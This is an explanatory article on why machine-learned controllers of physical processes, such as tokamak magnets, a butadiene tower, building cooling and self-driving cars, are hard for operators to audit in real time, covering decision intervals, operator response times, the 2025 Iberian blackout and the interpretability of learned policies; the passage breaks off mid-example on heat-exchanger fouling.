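# Why AI systems controlling physical processes are hard to audit in real time, and what monitoring tools operators have

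## How an AI controller is connected to a physical process

Chemical plants, power stations, cooling systems and vehicles all depend on automatic control, in which a device measures a quantity, computes a correction and moves a valve or motor. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the rule for that correction, but in some places a machine-learning system now produces it from recorded data or practice in a simulator. An AI controller is a machine-learned system whose outputs change a physical process, either directly or by changing the targets of simpler controllers. Its policy is the learned function that turns its inputs into actions.

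An operator on shift still watches the controller and can intervene. The operator needs to know whether the controller is doing the right thing now, and how to tell in time to act. Much of the answer depends on what the controller reads, what it can move, what other equipment stands between its output and the process, and how often it acts.

### The control loop and the layers around it

For example, a company might want to keep a tank half full while other parts of the plant draw liquid from the bottom at a rate that changes through the day. The setpoint, or target value, is 50%. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends a new position to the valve that lets liquid in at the top. This valve is the actuator, the device that changes the process. If the sensor reads 46%, the valve opens a little further and the level rises. The sensor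 then takes another reading, and the loop repeats.

Most loops of this kind use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, traces to Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. If *e* is the error, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller's output is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds in proportion to the present error. The integral term adds up past error, so that a small offset cannot persist for hours, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. An engineer chooses the gain for each term. Anyone who has the three gains and the recent record of the level can compute where the valve should be and compare that with its actual position.

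A large plant runs hundreds or thousands of these loops on its control system, which consists of the computers, networks and operator screens that handle ordinary control. Optimising control, which the industry calls advanced process control (APC), sits above some of the loops. Yokogawa describes it as a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and passes setpoints to the PID loops in real time. For the tank, it might raise the setpoint to 60% before heavy demand.

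Other layers act when control is not enough. If the level climbs to 80%, for example, an alarm alerts the operator to an abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The operator can switch the loop to manual and set the valve by hand. At 90%, an interlock closes the inlet regardless of the controller's output. An interlock is a fixed automatic rule that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a limit. A plant with serious hazards also has an independent shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it.

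The operator's screens display measurements and commands from these layers, and a database called the historian records them over time. The measurements, the commands and the three gains are nearly all there is to know about a PID loop.

### Advising, changing setpoints and moving valves

An AI system can join this arrangement at three points, and Yokogawa lists a product type for each. In an advisory role, the AI proposes setpoints and a person decides whether to enter them. In a supervisory role, it enters the setpoints itself and the ordinary control loops carry them out. In a direct role, it writes to the actuators without going through an ordinary control loop.

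Advice is the easiest of these to check, at least in principle, because nothing moves until a person has looked at the recommendation.

Supervisory control removes that pause but keeps a conventional controller between the AI and the hardware. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast example from fusion research. The team worked on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne (a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnets). They trained a neural network to take a desired plasma shape and output target currents for the magnet coils. Classical controllers then drive the coils to those currents. The team values this separation because it leaves a place for machine protection between the network and the hardware.

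The US tokamak DIII-D has a similar arrangement. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a framework for learned controllers. PACMAN sends requests to mid-level algorithms, one of which can reject a request for heating power that exceeds its configured limits. A process plant does much the same when it caps the setpoints an AI may enter, but the cap catches only gross errors. If an AI controller moved the tank's setpoint to 75% for no good reason, the PID loop would fill the tank to 75%, and an operator who checked the loop would find it working normally.

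In a direct role, the AI controller also replaces the conventional control loop. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes replacing TCV's nested controllers with one network that read the sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils. Engineers have no simple formula below such a network to work through. They have only the safeguards that the designers put around it: limits on its outputs, interlocks, the shutdown system, and sometimes a fallback controller, which is simpler and trusted and takes over when the AI controller loses its authority. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned driving planner at the Chinese company Meituan. In the production version, a rule-based planner takes over when none of the learned planner's candidate paths passes the safety checks.

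### How often AI controllers act

The decision interval, the time between one output and the next, varies greatly between processes and limits what anyone can check while the controller is running.

Plasma is one of the faster processes that AI controls. In one of the TCV experiments, the plasma's vertical instability had a growth rate above 1.4 kHz, so without correction a small displacement would nearly triple in about 0.7 milliseconds. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, which is less time than a person takes to react to a light. At its operating rate, it produced 2,000 sets of 19 voltages in that time.

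Control loops in cars are slower, but still too fast for a person to take part in each cycle. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which moved a driving policy from simulation to a real vehicle, onboard computing averaged 26.8 milliseconds per cycle. The policy took about 2 of those milliseconds, and a safety layer checked every command before the car acted on it. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a larger driving model that writes out its reasoning along with its planned path. On a high-end graphics processor, the model took 99 milliseconds per plan, including 70 for the reasoning text. A version without the text took 29 milliseconds.

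Process plants respond slowly compared with other systems that AI controls. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a distillation tower where operators used to adjust the valves several times an hour. Cooling systems for large buildings are also slow, because large volumes of water and air take minutes to change temperature.

| Process | Decision interval | What the figure is |
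|---|---|---|
| Magnet coils, TCV tokamak | 0.1 ms | Rate of the network in the 2022 experiments (Degrave and colleagues) |
| Plasma heating and fuelling, DIII-D tokamak | 5–50 ms | Design goal for PACMAN (*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*) |
| Car, small driving policy | 50 ms | Control loop on a real vehicle (*Sim2Real-AD*) |
| Car, model that writes out its reasoning | about 100 ms | Typical real-time requirement, which the model just met (*Alpamayo-R1*) |
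| Butadiene distillation tower | about 15 min | How often operators adjusted the valves before the AI took over, not the AI's own interval (Control Global) |

From top to bottom the intervals differ by a factor of nine million.

Designers cannot simply lengthen the control interval to make room for a check. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that learned driving models completed at least 91% of their routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay. At 150 milliseconds, collisions rose sharply. At 200, the models completed fewer than 9% of routes and collided on at least 83%. So any check inside a driving loop has to finish within tens of milliseconds, which is too little time for a human to do it.

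The top row of the table rests on a 2022 demonstration, and learned control of plasma is still experimental four years later. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned policy controlled the plasma's height on a Chinese machine during more than ten discharges. The policy kept the plasma within a few millimetres of its target, about as well as the machine's PID controller and with less effort from the coils. But it acted only inside a set window, 200 milliseconds long in one representative discharge, and the ordinary system was in control outside it. According to the same team's survey, PID remains the standard on most tokamaks. In September 2026, Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* likewise described most machine-learning tools for fusion machines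 as stand-alone demonstrations, the problem PACMAN is meant to solve.

### The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi

Direct AI control has gone further in a chemical plant, where it is now routine on at least one unit. ENEOS Materials, which was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022, makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan. One of its distillation towers purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the tower has to stay steady to maintain product quality. The company also wants to heat the tower with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. These two aims conflict, and rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

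Neither PID nor APC had managed this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company chose the tower for that reason and did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked.

The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa's engineers built a simulator of the tower and used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and learns to favour the actions that earn more. The two companies then checked the policy against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and afterwards against live data. According to Control Global, the team retrained the policy whenever its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

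The AI then spent six months in an advisory role. It recommended valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. The AI began writing to the valves itself only after this period. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran the tower for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have repeated the review and manual entry about 3,360 times in that period.

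"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits constrained the AI's outputs, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remained active, and an operator could stop the AI and return to conventional operation.

Operators considered using that stop. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story based on interviews at the plant, quotes a staff member who, during the 35 days, took several calls from operators asking whether they could switch the AI off. Nothing had gone wrong, but the AI was doing "things with the valves that they had not thought of", and it could move both valves at once, which a human operator could not do.

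After a maintenance shutdown, the trial resumed and ran for about a year, through seasonal temperature swings of roughly 40°C. The company then formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that steam use had fallen by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the level. According to Sakura, the AI had been in routine production for more than four years by 2026, and the company had traced no problems to the model.

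All of these figures come from the plant and from the vendor that sells the system, Yokogawa, which also sponsored the Control Global article. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the AI still runs the valves in ordinary production, since a company would be unlikely to keep a troublesome controller on a working tower for four years. The claim of "no problems" is less certain, because it depends on what the two companies count as a problem. The accounts also differ on whether the model was replaced. The 2023 announcement promotes the same model's ability to stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, while the customer story describes a new, more stable version starting in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both could be true if there was more than one shutdown, but anyone checking the tower's behaviour on a given day would first need to know which version was controlling the valves.

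### What a real-time audit has to establish

A real-time audit determines what a controller is doing, whether it is within limits, and whether the basis for its actions is sound, while there is still time to intervene. The operators who picked up the phone in early 2022 were attempting such an audit of the tower's controller.

At Yokkaichi, operators could read the valve positions on their screens. They could also see whether the level was within limits, because the plant runs a version of the policy that works within 5% of the target level in either direction. It was harder to tell why the AI had moved a valve. An unfamiliar movement might be a clever use of waste heat or the start of a mistake, and the two can look the same on a level chart for some time. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its algorithm, but in the published accounts the explanations came during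 engineering review, before the AI had control of the valves. During the run, operators could draw on their own experience or phone a colleague.

Investigators address the same questions after an incident, under much easier conditions. They know that something went wrong and roughly when, can spend weeks on a few minutes of data, and can replay the episode in a simulator with different inputs. The operator does not know in advance whether anything is wrong. The controller may be fine, as it was at Yokkaichi, and stopping it has drawbacks. The operator also needs an answer within the process safety time, which is the time from the start of a fault to the hazardous event if nobody intervenes. A later answer is too late to help the operator prevent the event, but it may still help the investigation and the next shift.

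## How quickly an operator can notice and respond

A control room shows more readings than one person can view at once, which can delay an operator in noticing a fault and responding to it. In 1964 the psychologist John Senders published a way to estimate how often someone must look at an instrument to keep track of it. His method also gives a rough limit on how much one person can watch.

### How many instruments one person can watch

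Suppose a reading rises and falls in a regular wave. Someone who looks less than twice per cycle can miss whole swings and cannot reconstruct the wave from what they saw. Real readings mix slow and fast movements, and the bandwidth *W* is the frequency of the fastest one. Senders took the rule from signal theory and applied it to people: an instrument with bandwidth *W* needs about 2*W* looks a second. If each look lasts *d* seconds, the instrument takes up a share 2*Wd* of the operator's time, and the shares for all the instruments cannot add up to more than the whole:

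$$\sum_i 2W_i d_i \le 1$$

An operator watching 20 instruments whose fastest swings last 20 seconds (*W* = 0.05 Hz) must look at each one every 10 seconds. If a look lasts 0.4 seconds, each instrument takes 4% of the operator's time and all 20 take 80%, leaving 12 seconds in every minute for phone calls, paperwork and thinking. If the readings move twice as fast, at 0.1 Hz, the same 20 instruments need 160% of the operator's time, so one person can't keep up.

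Senders tested the idea on five undergraduates, who watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz, and a camera filmed the students' eyes. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) reports that the students looked at a dial 0.05 + 2.44*W* times per second, where *W* is the pointer's bandwidth in Hz. This was fairly close to the prediction.

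His later experiments fitted the theory less well. Five high school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz, and the number of looks per second at each dial followed the line 0.18 + 0.61*W*, where *W* is the dial's bandwidth in Hz. On that line, the fastest dial got about 0.47 looks a second, half the rate the theory requires, while the slowest got more than three times its required rate.

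Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial version with 86 university students and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line. Participants caught only about half of the threshold crossings, even though responses within half a second either side counted, and they caught 31% on the slowest dial. This is not very surprising, because the six bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz. The theory therefore requires 2.4 looks a second, which at 0.4 seconds each would fill 96% of a person's time. People divided their looks in a way closer to the theory's predictions when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at the edges.

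The eye tracker also showed that people do not look at regular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look at fast-moving pointers. This behaviour fits conditional sampling, in which the state of a dial affects when the observer looks at it again. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* lists this as one of three models that Senders used.

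The 2*W* rule may be too strict. An operator who looks mainly at the readings closest to trouble can look less often, and one who reads a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only *W* looks a second in theory, which would bring the 160% case back to 80%. But both reductions depend on the readings giving some warning. If a learned controller moves a valve abruptly, with no earlier sign on the screen, the operator's last look at that valve doesn't help them decide when to look again.

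The same arithmetic shows when an operator can follow every move a controller makes. If an output can change every *T* seconds and each look takes *d* seconds, checking every change takes a share *d*/*T* of the operator's time. This share is negligible for a valve that moves every 15 minutes. For a car's steering command that changes every 50 milliseconds, following that one signal would take eight times as much time as the operator has.

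### From a fault to a finished response

Looking at the right instrument only starts the response. The measurement has to reach the screen, and the operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong, choose what to do and do it. Then the process itself takes time to react. All of this has to fit inside the process safety time:

$$t_{\text{display}} + t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{diagnosis}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{action}} + t_{\text{process}} < t_{\text{safety}}$$

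The tank in the earlier example has its alarm at 80% and its interlock at 90%. Suppose a faulty AI controller opens the inlet too far and the level starts to climb from 50%. The level rises by 0.5% a minute in one version and by 10% a minute in another, where the tank has a much larger inlet. In both, the operator is equally quick and relies on the alarm to notice the fault. The times below are invented but plausible for an operator who has other things to do.

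| Step | Slow tank | Fast tank |
|---|---|---|
| Level climbs to the alarm | 60 min | 3 min |
| Measurement reaches the screen | 10 s | 10 s |
| Operator notices the alarm | 50 s | 50 s |
| Diagnosis | 8 min | 8 min |
| Decision | 2 min | 2 min |
| Action (switch to manual, close the valve) | 1 min | 1 min |
| Inflow stops | 1 min | 1 min |
| **Response complete** | **73 min** | **16 min** |
| **Tank overflows if nobody acts** | **100 min** | **5 min** |

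On the slow tank, the operator finishes with 27 minutes to spare, at a level of 86.5%, before the interlock has to act. On the fast tank, the response comes 11 minutes too late, and only the interlock, which closes the inlet after four minutes, prevents an overflow. It would not help much if the operator were watching the level when it began to move, because the 13 minutes of human and process time exceed the five minutes available.

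After the alarm, the level has 10 percentage points left to rise before it triggers the interlock. The response takes 13 minutes, so the operator can finish it before the interlock acts only if the level rises by less than about 0.77 percentage points a minute. A faster screen would barely change that limit, since the display accounts for 10 seconds of the 13 minutes. Moving the alarm from 80% to 70% adds 20 minutes for the slow tank but only one minute for the fast one.

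Diagnosis is the longest human step here, and an AI controller can easily lengthen it because the operator has no simple formula to check the valve against. A phone call to a colleague, like the ones at Yokkaichi, can alone take several minutes. Noticing can also take much longer than 50 seconds, such as late in a shift, when attention has faded, or during an alarm flood.

### Measured response times

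Researchers have measured human response times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they need help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time is the interval between a request to take over (or a critical event on the road) and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average of the 520 mean times was 2.72 seconds. In that time, a car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres, and a driving policy with a 50-millisecond loop issues 54 commands.

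Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and much of that spread comes from the situation. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average. People who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although few studies made that comparison.

Drivers with a generous time budget also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over than drivers with a tight one, and in an experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds. Take-over time therefore partly reflects how long people think they have, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so. A quick take-over is not necessarily a good one. An earlier review they cite found that take-overs tended to be better when drivers had more time, and concluded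 that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. This is less than half the figure from the mostly simulated studies. The situations and drivers probably differed too, so the gap doesn't show that people respond twice as fast in real cars.

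Take-over times also have a long tail on the slow side, so a fair number of drivers need considerably longer than the average. Liang and colleagues propose judging a design by its "takeover buffer", the time budget minus the take-over time. This buffer can be negative for a driver who was watching a film even when it is comfortably positive for the average driver.

A few seconds is close to the best response time a control room can expect. A plant operator has to infer the problem from numbers and may have dozens of possible actions to choose from, while a driver who looks up can often see the problem through the windscreen and can only brake or steer.

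Nuclear safety rules allow far more time. A common convention in Europe, the 30-minute rule, requires automatic systems to keep a plant safe for the first half hour after an accident begins, without any action by the crew. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a company that wants to rely on an operator's action to show that the time available exceeds the time the crew needs. A trained crew will often respond correctly within minutes, but the half-hour allowance is deliberately pessimistic so that it covers slow responses as well as typical ones. Anyone relying on an operator to catch a faulty AI controller needs a similarly pessimistic allowance rather than an average response time.

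### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On an electricity grid, even an alert operator may have no time to respond. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The final report by a 49-member expert panel, published in March 2026, attributes the blackout to weaknesses in voltage control and in the settings of power plants. Although AI did not cause the blackout, the case is useful here because investigators timed it almost to the second.

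Grid voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. If it rose too far, protective devices disconnected generators from the grid. Those generators then stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and disconnected more generators.

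Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes two episodes in the half hour before the collapse, starting at 12:03 and 12:19, in which power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also pushed the voltage up. By 12:32 the swings had subsided and the voltage on the main 400 kV network had settled below 420 kV, which is within the normal European range, but it then began to climb.

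| Time | Event | Seconds since the climb began |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation | 57 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | 76 |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces | 77–78 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
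| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last link, disconnects | 84 |

Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 78 seconds after the voltage began to rise and 21 seconds after the first large disconnection made a serious problem obvious.

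Operators had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils absorb reactive power, and in Spain people switched them in and out by hand. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier because the swings had pulled the voltage too low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the European association of grid operators, and there was no time to switch in the rest.

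Control room operators could see the swings and the main voltages, and had been reacting to both all morning, but they could not see everything that was driving the voltage. According to pv magazine's report on the panel's findings, they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. The local distribution companies also lacked actual production data for units under 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar panels, some of which were disconnecting as the voltage rose.

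Decision-support software would probably not have closed the gap. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from a US research institute, notes that tools which simulate what could go wrong next typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers them. A tool on a five-minute cycle could easily have missed the whole climb. EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and warns that so many can leave operators less aware of the system's state. The public reports do not identify which tools the Spanish control room had, so outsiders cannot tell how well they worked.

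A rule based on how long a reading stays out of range can also miss such an event. The European scheme for classifying grid incidents counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds. In this blackout, the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, the voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for only 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reprinted in a Spanish blog post, *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Under the scheme, Spain therefore had no overvoltage violation.

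An operator had little hope of working out the order of events in 78 seconds, since the panel's 49 experts could not fully settle it in ten months. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's caveats that many events happened within a very short time, not all the data had accurate enough time stamps, and some owners had no fault records for the units that disconnected.

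The automatic emergency schemes in both countries acted fast enough and worked as designed, disconnecting customers to counter the falling frequency. But they could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, and EPRI notes that disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

How much time the operators had depends on when the trouble is taken to have started. The first significant voltage variations came at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. EPRI argues that such large swings are early signs of trouble, and asks why operators did not bring hydroelectric plants back online to steady the grid. Two Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's work, and both run power plants whose performance is also in question, so its emphasis on the control room deserves some caution. Its point about timing still seems right, because according to ENTSO-E's briefing, the reactors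 that operators connected helped hold the voltage steady until 12:32. Operators switching equipment by hand could influence the grid over minutes, but almost certainly not once the final voltage rise began.

### Approving, intervening and setting limits

Given these times, an operator can approve each action before it happens, intervene when something looks wrong while the controller acts, or set limits beforehand.

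Having an operator approve each action works when the controller acts rarely and the process can wait for an answer, as in the advisory months at Yokkaichi. If checking and entering one recommendation takes a minute, and a new one arrives every 15 minutes, this takes about 7% of the operator's time. Fifteen such controllers would take all of it, and the operator would probably become careless well before that point.

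Intervening by exception saves that effort, but the whole response chain then has to fit inside the process safety time, with a margin for slow responses. An AI controller could adjust the slow tank's inlet valve ten times a second, far too often for anyone to follow, and the operator could still stop it in time because the level takes 100 minutes to reach the top. The controller's speed matters less than how fast the worst credible fault develops and whether the operator can recognise it from the level without understanding each valve movement.

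When an operator cannot notice and respond in time, people can only set limits beforehand. This is true of the fast tank, the coils of a tokamak and most of what a self-driving car does. The operator or engineer chooses how far the controller may move an actuator, when the interlock acts and what triggers a fallback controller. The equipment then applies those settings during the event without human intervention.

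A single controller can fall under more than one of these arrangements. An operator may have an hour to catch a slow drift in the tank's level but no time to deal with a valve that suddenly opens fully. It makes more sense to assess each possible fault separately than to label the whole system "supervised". Switching Spain's reactors by hand was adequate for the ordinary rise and fall of voltage over a day but far too slow for a climb that took 78 seconds. The panel now recommends automatic switching, with people deciding in advance at what voltage each reactor connects.

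## Why a learned controller's actions are hard to interpret

Having more time would not, on its own, let operators judge whether an AI controller is acting sensibly. Some controllers are already slow enough for a person to read every command. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that DeepMind and Google tested on the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building. Every five minutes it chose values for 12 outputs, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. An operator who spent ten seconds on each output would finish in two minutes but still not know why the controller had chosen those values.

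### Recomputing a conventional loop and a learned policy

Many conventional loops use only the proportional and integral terms of the PID formula, $u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt$. Suppose the tank from the earlier example has a setpoint of 50% and a level of 46%, so the error is 4 points. The engineer has set $K_p$ to 2 and $K_i$ to 0.5 per minute, and the errors so far add up to 60 point-minutes. The valve should then be at 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 60 = 38%. If it is at 70%, something is wrong. The valve may have stuck, or somebody may have switched the loop to manual.

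The calculation also shows why the valve is open as far as it is: 8 points come from the level being low now, and 30 come from the shortfall that has built up. In steady running, the contribution from the accumulated shortfall settles at whatever opening matches the outflow.

Anyone with a neural network's weights and inputs can repeat its calculation exactly, but the result doesn't come with an explanation. The cooling controller reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of commands that respect its fixed limits. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the values of 24 measurements that have to stay within bounds. The controller discards combinations predicted to break a bound. It then usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks.

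The complete reason for a command is that it scored best out of 100,000 candidates, which does little to help someone who wants to know whether a pump should be running so hard. Luo and colleagues give layer sizes that imply roughly 800,000 weights in each network, and no single weight represents a pump's efficiency or a pipe's resistance.

The controller also uses 5% of its decisions to collect data by trying combinations that look promising but uncertain. At one decision every five minutes, this comes to about 14 experiments a day. An operator cannot tell an experiment from an ordinary command unless the display marks it. An engineer who wants to reproduce an experiment later needs the random numbers as well as the weights.

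### Commands that make sense only together

A PID loop normally has one measurement and one output, so an operator can judge it without looking at other loops. That doesn't work for a controller that trades one machine off against another. In a cooling plant, chillers move heat from the building's water into a second water loop, and cooling towers release that heat outdoors. In one of the experiments, the conventional controller kept the second loop's temperature setpoint constant, while the AI controller tended to set it lower. The lower setpoint increased the towers' power use but reduced the chillers' by more, so an operator looking only at the towers would have thought the AI controller was wasting power.

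A command can also depend on inputs that are not on the operator's screen. When a sensor reading was missing, the cooling controller could use an older one, so it sometimes acted on a different number from the one an operator would look up. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network at a research factory in Germany, where a learned controller makes a decision every three minutes. Its inputs include electricity prices and how long each of two combined heat and power units has been running. A rule stops it from shutting a unit down within three hours of starting it, so someone who sees a unit running when it is unprofitable needs to know when it started to tell whether the rule is the reason.

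Some learned policies also carry an internal memory from one decision to the next, made up of numbers that don't correspond to any measurement. A PI loop's memory is a single number, the accumulated error, which engineers understand.

### Correct actions that look like faults

Operators often recognise trouble because a plant is behaving unusually. But unusual behaviour is a poor sign of trouble when a company has installed a controller because it might find better ways to run the plant. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an earlier system that cooled Google's data centres. It surprised operators by producing colder water than normal in winter, which turned out to save energy. Operators had also learned from it to spread the cooling load over more machines rather than fewer.

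In the later experiments, the controller set a chiller to 47°F, although the water supplied to the building could be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). This setting met the limit because the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit applied. An operator who lowered the setpoint to 45°F would have wasted energy, but one who had learned to trust apparent violations might ignore a real one the next time.

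Unusual behaviour can also be bad. The learned controller at the German factory left one of the heat and power units off the whole time and kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging. Lademann and colleagues write that this "differs fundamentally" from the rule-based strategy it replaced. Over 90 simulated days it worked well, with operating costs of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8 for the rule-based strategy. But over three days on the real network, the same pattern cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and the water fell further short of its target temperature (3.5°C against 1.1°C). Three days is a short test, and the two real runs started from different conditions. Still, an operator could not have told from the switching pattern alone whether the controller was performing well or badly.

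### Why the controller runs close to its limits

The cooling controller's reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. Producing warmer water takes less energy, and the reward contains no penalty for approaching the temperature limit, so the highest-reward temperature is right at the limit. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes the simplest case, a training task whose optimal policy is to use the highest possible chiller temperature.

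The controller's safety margin depends on how much the predictions of its ten networks vary. It rejects a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation exceeds the limit. If the predictions converge as the networks see more data, the controller will run closer to the limit, whether or not those predictions are accurate.

On most equipment, a reading just below its limit suggests that something has gone wrong. Here, the controller produces such readings when it is working well, so operators lose a useful warning sign. Because the process is already close to its limit, a real fault also has less far to push it before doing harm.

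Conventional optimising control also runs processes close to their limits. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012), an engineer at a control company describes using it to "push the process against its multiple constraints simultaneously and continuously". Companies pay for optimisation partly because human operators tend to leave a comfortable margin between the process and its limits, which costs money.

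### Retraining, and the missing alternative

Operators can get used to a strange controller if it stays the same. But Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day on all the data collected so far, so an operator who had learned its behavior in July could be watching a rather different controller in September, even though no one had decided to change how it behaved. Retraining can change all of a neural network's weights, and engineers can compare the old and new versions only on the inputs they think to try. With a PI loop, by contrast, retuning changes two numbers, and an engineer can work out on paper how both versions would respond to the same error.

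Leaving the policy unchanged is only a partial solution because equipment wears out, companies add machines and electricity tariffs change. Lademann and colleagues point out that such changes may require engineers to update the simulator, retrain the controller and search again for good training settings.

The Google team tested new models before using them and found a serious problem that the ordinary error score did not reveal. Its early models predicted energy use quite accurately but made no use of the controller's commands. The conventional controller had rarely varied its commands, so a model trained on its records could predict well from conditions such as the weather and the cooling load alone.

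The engineers found it by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction moved in the right direction. For example, running two chillers instead of one should use more energy when the cooling load is 200 tons and less when it is 800 (a ton is about 3.5 kW). A few dozen such relationships became the main test for whether to deploy a new model. This is a sensible way to catch a broken model, but it covers only relationships the experts already know, so a model could pass every test and still behave unexpectedly in a situation the tests don't cover.

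When an operator wants to check a single odd command, the historian records what happened next but not what would have happened under another command. Trials at a university and a commercial building avoided this problem by comparing averages. For three months at each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days. The analysis excluded the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The plant used 9% less energy under the AI at the university and 13% less at the commercial building.

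This is fairly good evidence that the AI was better on average at those two sites, although its developers ran the comparison. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. But an average doesn't show whether any particular command was good. The savings also grew over the experiment, and the team could not separate the effects of a better model, software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

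Engineers also regularly compared the AI's commands with those of the conventional controller. This comparison shows where the two controllers disagree, but not which one is right. Several times, it revealed that the team had given the AI unnecessarily strict limits.

### How feedback hides faults

All of this assumes that the operator can see when something in the plant needs explaining. Any controller that works well, learned or not, tends to make problems harder to see by compensating for them.

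Consider a heat exchanger in which steam heats a liquid to 80°C. A control loop measures the temperature at the outlet and adjusts the steam valve. Over time, deposits build up on the metal between the steam and the liquid, which engineers call fouling. The heat that passes through is

$$Q = U A\,\Delta T$$

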